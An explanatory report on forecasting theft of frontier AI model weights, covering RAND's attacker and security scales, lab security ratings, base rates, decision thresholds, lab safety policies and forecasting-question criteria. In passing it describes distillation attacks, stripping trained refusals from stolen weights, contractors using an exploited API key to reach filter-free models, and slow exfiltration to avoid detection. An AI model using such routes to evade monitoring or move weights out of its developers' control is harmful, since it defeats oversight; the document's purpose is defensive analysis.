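# Using forecasts of model-weight theft and other low-probability security events in AI lab decisions

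## Model weights, who might steal them, and how well labs protect them

A theft forecast puts a probability on an event such as "a foreign state copies this company's best AI model within the next twelve months". The companies at risk include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and are usually called frontier labs because they build the most capable models of the day. They keep those models on machines under their control and sell access over the internet. The likelihood of theft partly determines how much a lab should spend on guarding the machines, whether it should train or release a model with its existing defences, and when it should ask a government for help. Nobody knows that likelihood, but forecasters, security engineers and intelligence analysts have ways of estimating the chance of rare events from thin evidence. The estimate starts from what there is to steal, who wants it and what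 defences protect it.

### What a copied file gives its holder

Model weights are the numbers that make up a model such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude. Training adjusts them, using enormous quantities of data, until the model works well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, puts the weight files of frontier models in the terabytes and cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, according to RAND, needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the stolen weights. RAND estimated at the time that the computing power cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The architecture, which specifies how the numbers fit together, is a far smaller secret than the weights, more employees have to know it, and a thief might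 be able to work it out from the weights.

Most of the restrictions on a commercial model are not in the weights file. The lab's servers screen requests, log them and cut off abusive customers, but these controls don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. Refusals trained into the weights remain in the copy, but whoever holds the file can weaken them with further training. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company document of that name, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a model that the company restricts to invited users because of its hacking ability. The difference is that Fable 5 runs behind a broader set of blocking filters, so someone who copied the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

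A lab also cannot revoke a stolen copy of a model the way it can cancel a stolen password, but the advantage the copy gives fades over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect training methods, reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months among language models from 2012 to 2023. On that trend, a rival could train an equal model two years later with an eighth of the original computing power. A stolen model is therefore worth most when it is new, and each new model renews the lab's exposure to theft.

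Weight theft here means copying the weights of a closed model without being entitled to them, whether or not anyone finds out. News reports often also use "theft" for a distillation attack, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. The rival needs a model to start from, the computing power to train it and a great many answers, and it ends up with a different file that has some of the original's abilities. It must also send its questions through the victim's servers, where the victim can notice and block them. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models in this way, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). If a forecast of "model theft" included distillation, the event would already have happened by Anthropic's account. The literature does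 not always separate the two either. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 routes by which an attacker might obtain a model's weights or an imitation of them.

People can also misuse a model through an account, without taking its weights. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program query a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was available to them for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It could do so because the weights had never left its machines.

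### Who would want the file

American writers on the subject worry mostly about China. An article in War on the Rocks (2025), an online defence journal, describes a Chinese monopoly on advanced AI as the strategic danger and attacks on financial markets and critical infrastructure as the more immediate one. It adds that Russia's intelligence services could steal the same secrets. A state that copies a model can immediately catch up with a rival's abilities and use them for hacking or weapons research without an American company monitoring its requests. It can also study the copy for weaknesses in systems that its adversaries depend on.

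A more specific motive for stealing model weights emerged on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten existing encryption. Foreign intelligence services already collect encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. If they stole a model good enough to have made one of these discoveries, they might be able to use it to make the discovery again.

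A competing company would steal model weights to benefit from research it did not pay for. It usually has the hardware to run the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, cite an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Using the model in public is harder, because a product that behaves exactly like another firm's invites suspicion and lawsuits. Distillation also gives a competitor part of the benefit with less risk. Theft makes more sense for a company whose government wants the weights stolen and will protect the company afterwards, though such a company is hard to distinguish from the state itself.

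Criminals who stole a model's weights could extort the lab, sell the weights, or use the model for fraud and intrusion. A well-funded gang could rent enough computing power to run one copy. One terabyte of weights, for example, fits into the memory of thirteen specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, though a working system needs somewhat more. The gang could not afford to run thousands of copies at once, which a state or a large company would want for a national hacking programme or for speeding up its own AI research. But some harms need only one copy. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article on the security of unreleased models, lists novel pandemics as a possible result of theft by malicious actors, along with faster cyberattacks.

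These thieves would also differ in whether they keep the theft secret. An extortionist has to tell the victim, and a seller has to tell buyers, but an intelligence service has good reason to hide the theft for as long as the weights are useful. News reports will therefore skew towards thefts by criminals and careless insiders, even if states steal more often.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

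The usual terms come from two matching scales that RAND published in 2024. The operational capacity scale (OC1 to OC5) ranks attacking operations by their people, time, money and prior access. The security level scale (SL1 to SL5) ranks defences by the strongest operation they should keep out.

| | Attacking operation (OC) | People | Time | Budget | What the matching defence (SL) should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
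| 1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Likely thwart them |
| 2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Likely thwart most |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Likely thwart them |
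| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Likely thwart most |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Plausibly claim to thwart most |

Levels 4 and 5 matter for theft by a state. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A lab could therefore face an OC4 operation without being one of a foreign government's top targets. The $10 million budget for an OC4 operation is about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. That figure also overstates what one more attack costs a state, since the state has already paid for reusable hacking tools and access to communications networks.

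The wording in the last column gets more cautious towards the bottom of the table, and a defence that stops "most" operations can still leave a substantial risk. Suppose an SL4 lab stops 95% of the OC4 operations against it and faces five in a year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A security level describes how a defence should fare against one class of operation, so converting it into a yearly probability also requires an estimate of how many operations the lab will face.

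Both scales rest on RAND's judgement, which drew on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The scales may also be going out of date. RAND defined attackers partly by how many people they had, and AI now does some of those people's work. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic concluded that attackers with AI can work faster and on more fronts with fewer resources. Ten professionals in 2026 may therefore be able to do what took a larger team when RAND drew up its table.

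There is little doubt that states can breach well-defended organisations. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In December 2026, US officials said they suspected hackers with ties to China of using AI tools to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to a New York Times story summarised in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). None of this proves that anyone has tried as hard to steal model weights, but the labs are acting as though someone will. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

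### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Two people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper the ratings, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). If the ratings are right, the two companies can keep out most criminals but cannot reliably keep out a capable intelligence service. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

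Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's story. Anthropic's objection deserves some weight, because outside reviewers can miss confidential controls as well as vulnerabilities. Inside knowledge would presumably matter most when judging whether a company is at a given security level or just below it.

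The dispute makes little difference for theft by a state, though. Faisal quotes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company put sophisticated insiders and states with chains of novel zero-day attacks "out of scope" for its current safeguards. (A zero-day attack uses a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the standard of security against such attackers and that it is investing heavily to get there. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. So a forecaster can reasonably start from SL3 for these two labs, allowing for some error in either direction, and can be fairly confident that neither has reached SL4.

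Getting there would take more than money. Rosen told the Financial Times that the labs would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive material, all of which could slow the development of models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do far more and "should frankly be required to". Whether the extra protection is worth the delay depends on how much theft it would prevent, and a security rating alone is not enough to decide that.

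### Putting a probability on it

The probability of an event like China stealing Anthropic's weights is a degree of belief, because there is no long series of identical years in which to count how often it happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% finds the theft about as credible as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of twenty, and would have no preference between receiving $100 if the theft happens and receiving $100 if the marked ball is drawn. Two people with different information can hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake.

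Forecasters can keep their beliefs about weight theft realistic by checking them against base rates. A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, and it gives the forecaster a starting point before considering what is special about the case at hand. If 2 of 100 comparable companies lost their most valuable secrets to a state in a typical year, the starting point is 2% a year. The hard part is deciding which companies are comparable.

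A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about one in twenty of the events they give 5% occur. One forecast isn't enough to judge calibration, and judging it from many takes a long time when the events are rare. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of theft at 2% and another at 6%. After ten years without a theft, the record favours the first by only about 1.5 to 1, since (0.98/0.94)¹⁰ is roughly 1.5. A lab has to decide which analyst to trust before a theft happens.

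A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else, such as "the chance of theft next year if we reach SL4" compared with "the chance if we stay at SL3". Managers need this kind most, because the difference between the two figures is an estimate of how much the extra security reduces the risk. The comparison can mislead if the condition is itself evidence about the threat. A lab may rush towards SL4 because it has learned of an attack, in which case an outsider could reasonably give it a higher chance of theft than a lab that stays at SL3. For a spending decision, the forecaster has to compare the same lab, facing the same threat, with and without the new defences.

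Weight theft is difficult for all of these tools. There is no confirmed public case of a state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, so the most obvious base rate has a numerator of zero. The publicly known leaks of leading models, from Meta and Mistral, were not confirmed state operations. The absence of cases is only slightly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that counting detected operations would systematically underestimate how often such attacks happen and how feasible they are. A lab at SL3 with no known theft might not have been seriously targeted, might have stopped the attempts, or might have lost its weights without noticing.

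The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. Copying one terabyte out of a lab takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, and the lab can watch for a transfer that fast. At one megabit per second, the transfer is much easier to hide but takes about three months, which is still within the year that an OC4 operation has.

Theft is also hard to forecast because attackers, unlike earthquakes, adapt to defences. An intelligence service that finds the network closed can try an employee, a supplier or the data centre, so a defence that would have blocked half of last year's attacks may prevent much less than half of next year's thefts. Attackers' interest in stealing weights also changes. It rises as models become more useful, and may fall if distillation or their own research gives them enough of what they want. Figures from past attacks therefore reflect different incentives from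 those future attackers will have.

People in the field often call weight theft a "low-probability" event, but that label needs checking before anyone relies on it. As an invented example, if criminals have a 0.5% chance per year of stealing one lab's weights and a state has a 4% chance, then over five years the chances are about 2.5% for criminals and 18% for a state. With four such labs, the five-year chance of a state stealing weights from at least one is about 56%, if the thefts are independent. They probably aren't, because one agency with one good exploit might succeed against several labs or fail against all of them, which would lower the figure. If only a quarter of state thefts ever become public, the 4% annual chance of a state theft at one lab becomes a 1% chance of a theft that the public hears about.

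## Which lab decisions a theft forecast could change

A forecast of weight theft is worth making only if some plausible answer would change what the lab does. Suppose, as an invented example, that moving training onto a sealed network would cost a lab $40 million a year and halve the yearly chance of theft by a state, and that a theft would do $1 billion of harm, including harm to people outside the company. If the yearly chance is 2%, the network prevents an average of $10 million of harm a year and isn't worth its price. At 15%, it prevents $75 million and clearly is worth it. The network breaks even at 8%, so the lab needs to know whether the chance is above or below that.

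Suppose the same lab is considering hardware security keys, small devices that staff need in order to log in, for everyone who can reach the weights. The keys cost $200,000 a year and cut the chance of theft by a tenth. They are worth buying if the yearly chance of theft is above 0.2%. The lab should buy them whether the chance is 2% or 15%, so for this decision it doesn't need to work out which figure is right.

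The lab can also use the point at which the answer changes to judge how precise a forecast has to be. If its advisers' estimates for the sealed network range from 10% to 20%, every estimate supports building it, so the advisers don't need to settle their differences. If the estimates range from 4% to 12%, more work on the forecast could change the decision. Even then, the forecast is useless if a law or contract has already settled the matter, or if the lab has already signed the lease on an ordinary data centre.

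The main decisions that can depend on theft need different probabilities, over different periods:

| Decision | Probability it needs | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | Theft with the new defence, and without it | The years in which the defence will be in use |
| Staff access to weights | Theft through someone with access, before and after shortening the list | A year, or until the next access review |
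| Where to store weights | Theft from each site or supplier | The length of the contract |
| Training or internal use | Theft of this model if work starts now, and if it starts later | From the first version worth stealing until rivals have an equal model |
| Timing of release | Theft before defenders have prepared for the model | Usually months |
| Government help | Theft by an attacker the lab cannot stop alone, with and without the help | Weeks for a warning, years for vetting staff or building secure sites |
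| Disclosure | A theft that would matter to investors or regulators, or one that has already happened | The next year for a general warning, the past for a suspected theft |

### Spending, access and storage

Large defences take a long time to build, so a forecast for a spending decision should cover the period after the defence starts working. The threat may have grown by then. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes three trends that the company expects will make its weights harder to protect. Its computing is spreading across more providers, some with less mature security than others. Models are improving faster than defences, which attracts more capable attackers. And as Anthropic makes distillation and anonymous use harder, theft becomes more attractive by comparison. A lab that applied this year's probability to each of the next five years would therefore probably underestimate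 the risk.

When deciding how many staff can access the weights, a lab needs to know how much a shorter list would reduce the risk of theft. If 200 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, the total risk is about 2% a year. Cutting the list to 50 lowers it to 0.5%, though it would hinder some research. (These figures are also invented.) If the lab requires two people to approve access, as Anthropic does, a dishonest employee needs a second person's approval, so the forecaster has to estimate the chance that two employees collude or that one deceives the other.

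In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the attackers that its main security standard had to stop. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, records two reasons. First, Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk it was guarding against would arise if large numbers of people had an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) than through theft. Second, it reasoned that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. The first argument is reasonable for weapons made by amateurs, but it does not cover what a state could do with a single copy. The second is weaker, because a state needs to recruit only one suitable employee.

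A lab choosing where to store its weights needs a separate theft estimate for each site, because a thief needs only one copy. If each of three sites has an independent 2% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 5.9%. Each estimate should include the risk from the storage provider's own staff. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts employees of Amazon and Google among the attackers Anthropic had committed to stopping. Anthropic could in principle exempt them as highly sophisticated attackers, but people consulted for the post thought that reading very unlikely. Under either reading, the storage decision depends on how likely a provider's employee is to copy the weights and whether another provider would be safer.

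### Training, internal use and release

Training produces partly finished copies of a model, called checkpoints, which can be stolen before training ends. A lab can reduce this risk by delaying training until its security improves. Anthropic delayed training in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved its next frontier model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend. It also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing its models.

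Anthropic told prospective investors that it had put off pretraining a model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Because a delay can set a lab back in this way, the lab should want to know how much protection the delay provides.

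According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said that Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Comparing theft forecasts for different start dates could help to define "satisfied". Suppose the security team estimates a 12% chance that the new model will be stolen in its first year if training starts in January, and a 9% chance if it starts in March. Managers can then decide whether reducing the risk by three percentage points justifies waiting two more months. If the estimate is 12% for both dates, because the remaining weaknesses would take a year to fix, the two-month delay would not reduce the risk of theft.

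Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but its weights can still be stolen from the company's servers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which it used heavily for its own coding and other work but had no plans to release. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic kept its weight security at the same level even though Model 2 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic did begin with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls. A theft forecast could help a lab decide how long to keep such limits and how many servers should hold a copy of the weights.

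Theft often matters less than misuse by customers when a lab decides when to release a model. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. That reason would hold even if nobody could steal the weights. Theft matters more when a lab delays a release to give defenders a head start. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release while it ran Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. If defenders need six months to repair their systems, the lab needs to know how likely a hostile state is to get a copy of the model in that time. If the chance is 1%, the lab can largely keep its plan, but a 30% chance would be a reason to bring in more defenders sooner.

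### Governments, investors and regulators

A lab has most reason to ask a government for help when it faces an attacker that it cannot stop alone. It then needs to estimate how much a particular kind of help would reduce the risk. An intelligence warning might be useful within days, but vetting employees or building a protected data centre could take years. The government may also have intelligence that the lab lacks. A lab that estimates a 2% chance of theft might raise its estimate to 10% if it saw that intelligence, so it can make sense to ask for information even when the estimate is too low to justify asking for protection.

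Ortutay reports that Amodei has also called for rules that would stop a company from training or releasing a sufficiently capable model until its safeguards had improved to match the model's capabilities. Under such rules, a lab would have to improve its defences even if it thought theft unlikely. Nuclear regulators take a similar approach with a design basis threat, a specified attacker that a facility must be able to withstand regardless of how likely an attack is.

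Investors need to know about thefts that would affect the business, which are not always the most harmful ones. A state could use a stolen model for hacking without the lab losing any customers. Anthropic has had to consider this difference since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. US securities rules adopted in 2023 generally require a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If a lab finds an unexplained transfer from a server that holds weights, it may have to decide whether the incident is material without knowing what was transferred. It then needs to know the probability that a theft has already happened, given its logs.

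### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's policy for dangerous models relies mostly on arguments and safeguards, with few probabilities. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, has a table of capability thresholds, with the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. In the industry column, Anthropic recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or greatly accelerate research in key fields, including AI.

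Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry. For the weapons models, it promises to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3) to a wider set of uses. For the research models, it plans ambitious security research aimed at "the world's best-resourced attackers", along with complete logs of critical AI development that AI can search for signs of intruders or disloyal insiders. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

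Anthropic's policy promises to delay development or deployment in two situations that involve highly capable models. The first is a clear lead, meaning that Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it lost the lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can already make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until its own protection was at least as good as theirs. Both promises depend on forecasts of what competitors will do, but the policy does not give a probability at which evidence becomes "clear" or "strong".

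The industry recommendations also depend on a probability but give no figure for it. For both the weapons models and the research models, a developer should argue that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic used to list controls for future models but dropped the lists as "overly rigid". It prefers to focus on which attackers a developer has to stop and how good the developer's argument is.

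Anthropic's current protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel exploits. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the company's original reason for excluding state programmes that specifically target it, which was that a model at that level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Anthropic expected tests to confirm this, but it had not shown that theft was unlikely. The low-harm argument weakens as models improve. For models that automate research, Anthropic's own industry recommendations cover attackers backed by "top-tier states".

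The August 2026 risk report's appendix on weight security lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the network, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts and a list of programs allowed to run. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them and did not say which six. The missing details matter to an outside forecaster because a limit on outgoing data, for example, is much less effective if even one cluster that holds weights is exempt.

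*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* relays the appendix's account of attackers and controls but gives no probability of theft. The company expresses its overall ratings in words, and they cover broad categories of catastrophe to which theft could contribute. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated three of its four categories "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them. It rated the fourth, novel chemical and biological weapons, "low" with substantial uncertainty. The August report raised the rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

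thezvi does not think there is a strict definition that separates these labels. For automated research, Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. Admitting disagreement is better than inventing a precise figure, but the labels are hard to use in a decision. One manager might take "low" to mean 1% and another 10%, which would lead them to opposite conclusions about the $40 million network. Anthropic has been more specific about relative risk. In February it gave an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large" increase.

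### How an expectation triggered a security policy

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how a company can act on a forecast before the event. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubled rate of AI progress and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. A doubled rate means two years of normal progress in one. If normal progress multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by 9 each year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

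In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

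Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published a document on its new Mythos 5.2 model and concluded there, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

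Labs have good reason to act on what they expect before they can observe it. Researchers finish much of the work behind a model before anyone can measure the results, and Anthropic has admitted that it failed to identify a past acceleration until afterwards. The case for acting early is even stronger for theft, because a lab that waits to observe a theft before improving its security may never detect it, or may detect it only after the weights are gone.

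But the rule does not define "expect". One executive might think a 55% chance of doubling is enough, while another wants 90%. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the size and timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects. The company also redacted forecasts that METR had seen. Outsiders therefore cannot check later whether the forecast was right.

Meeting the threshold put into effect Anthropic's own plans for security research and logging, and a requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, but it did not commit the company to SL4. The forecast that triggered these measures was about the pace of AI research, so it contains no estimate of how likely theft is or how much the measures would reduce that likelihood.

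A lab could write a more precise rule for theft, such as a commitment to start building a sealed network if it forecasts more than an 8% chance that a state will steal its model weights within twelve months. Managers could still change the rule. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated research threshold in both April and July 2026, and thezvi expects labs to find a way around a threshold when the model that crosses it seems harmless. But a number and a date would make it clear when a lab had changed its mind.

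### Other companies and the law

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that other companies also promised to protect more dangerous models from more sophisticated thieves. These companies set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards were inadequate.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required security controls, including restricted access, layered defences and outside audits, for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and hacking. For the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI had not yet specified adequate controls and said it would halt further development until it had. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale, recommending, for example, SL2 for models that greatly help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Neither company made its requirements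 depend on a probability of theft.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company, but lets them choose their defences. Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, then adopt the code's listed measures or equally effective alternatives.

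| Policy or law | Probability | Attacker | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | An argument that catastrophe is not "significantly more likely", without a figure | The strongest plausible attackers, for the most capable models | No fixed list for future models |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None for theft | No fixed class | A list for "High" capability |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None for theft | Implied by RAND's security levels | Implied by RAND's security levels |
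| SB 53 | None for theft | Anyone inside or outside the company | The developer describes its own |
| EU Code of Practice | An estimate for each systemic risk, in numbers or words | The developer specifies them | A list, or equivalent measures |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a forecast, but it requires companies to estimate the risk of harms such as a biological attack, and they may give the estimate in words rather than numbers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the code and partly on SB 53, warns that METR does not believe the policy reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company can therefore follow these rules without knowing whether its weights are safe enough.

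The two sets of rules also differ on when a company must report a theft it discovers. Under the EU code, a company must report a serious security breach, including the copying of weights, within five days of learning of it. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but its provision on unauthorised access covers stolen weights only if the theft results in injury or death. If a state stole a model's weights for its own research, the company could therefore have to report the theft under the EU code but not under that provision of SB 53. A company needs a separate forecast for each set of rules to estimate how likely it is to have to report a theft.

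## Writing the question, and what public forecasts say

An engineer, a lawyer and an executive at the same lab could answer "Will our weights be stolen?" with 15%, 5% and 1% without disagreeing. The engineer might mean a spy copying the newest model, the lawyer a breach the company would have to report, and the executive a copy appearing on the internet. So before a lab asks anyone for a probability, it has to write resolution criteria, the rules for judging whether the forecast event has happened.

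### What the rules have to fix

Resolution criteria for weight theft have to specify the model, the attacker, what counts as theft, the period, the evidence needed and who judges it. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…* is a detailed public example from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The question's rules run to several hundred words and still leave gaps.

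The Russian question covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue, so stealing a small, old model wouldn't count. It also covers unfinished models, but its rules conflict on which ones. One rule requires a checkpoint to be at least 70% of the way through training, while another requires only "frontier capabilities". If Russia stole a very capable checkpoint at 60%, the judge would have to choose between the two rules.

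The attackers can be Russian intelligence services, known hacking groups or private citizens, but an authoritative source has to describe them as sophisticated or capable of complex intrusions. An agent who got the weights by bribing a technician might not qualify, even though Russia would have the same weights. A lab that cares about the consequences of theft should define the attacker by who ends up with the weights, regardless of how sophisticated the operation was.

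Theft should mean that a usable copy has left the lab's control. The Russian question requires confirmation that the weights were copied out of the organisation, and it excludes code, training data and designs taken without the weights. A lab should also decide whether a compressed copy counts, and how to treat a thief who already has an earlier version. Such a thief might need only the changes made by later training, which could be a much smaller file.

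The question needs a deadline for the theft and a deadline for the evidence. In the Russian question, both have to occur before 2030, so if investigators traced a December 2029 theft to Russia in February 2030, the answer would be no.

An attribution by certain governments, including those of the US, the UK and EU members, counts as evidence for the question. So does a statement by the victim or a report by a large security firm, with corroboration, and so does investigative journalism that meets a high standard. A denial by the victim counts heavily against resolving the question as yes. Outsiders have little better evidence, but this rule lets a company that may have good reason to deny the theft influence how the question resolves.

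### Theft, detection and disclosure

A question that depends on a public announcement measures whether a theft happens, whether anyone detects it, and whether someone who knows tells the public. Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of losing its weights in some period, would detect half of such thefts, and disclose half of those it detected. The chance that the question resolves yes is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Treating that 5% as the chance of theft would understate the risk by a factor of four. If the question also required a named culprit, and investigators could name one in half of the disclosed cases, the figure would drop to 2.5%.

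A "no" is then weak evidence that no theft took place. In the same example, the chance of a theft that stays hidden is 15%, and the chance of a "no" is 95%. If the question resolves no, the chance that a theft took place falls only from 20% to 15/95, or about 16%.

Better monitoring can also raise the forecast. If the lab increases its detection rate from 50% to 90%, the chance of a disclosed theft rises from 5% to 9%, even if thieves succeed no more often. An executive who used the public forecast to measure risk would wrongly conclude that the risk had nearly doubled.

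*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that reviews draft questions to class a question as bad if the event may well have happened but the relevant information might not appear until after the resolution date. Questions about theft by an intelligence service often fail that test. A forecasting tournament can drop them, but hidden theft is one of the events a lab most needs to plan for, so the lab has to estimate the probability of theft and the probability of detection separately.

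### What Metaculus and Manifold show

Metaculus is a website that collects and combines probabilities from volunteers. Its broadest question on this topic, *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…*, covers theft or leaks before 2030. The title sets no limit on who the attacker is or how important the system is, so the answer would apparently be yes if an employee posted a minor model online, even with no state involved.

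Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* is narrower, because it requires Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic to disclose that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attacker stole a proprietary model's weights. An announcement by the US government alone would not be enough, and an employee leaving with the weights on a drive might not count as a cyberattack. One trader called the bet a "triple hurdle" because an attack has to succeed, the attacker has to take the weights specifically, and the lab has to announce it. Another pointed to a 2023 breach of an internal OpenAI forum that became public only in 2024. A similar delay could push a lab's disclosure of a theft past the question's deadline.

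Forecasters can also be unsure about the past. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* concerns whether OpenAI weights got out during an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The 7% forecast is the chance of confirmation by the deadline. A forecaster who thought there was only a one-in-three chance of confirmation by then if the weights had got out could give 7% while believing there was a 21% chance that they had.

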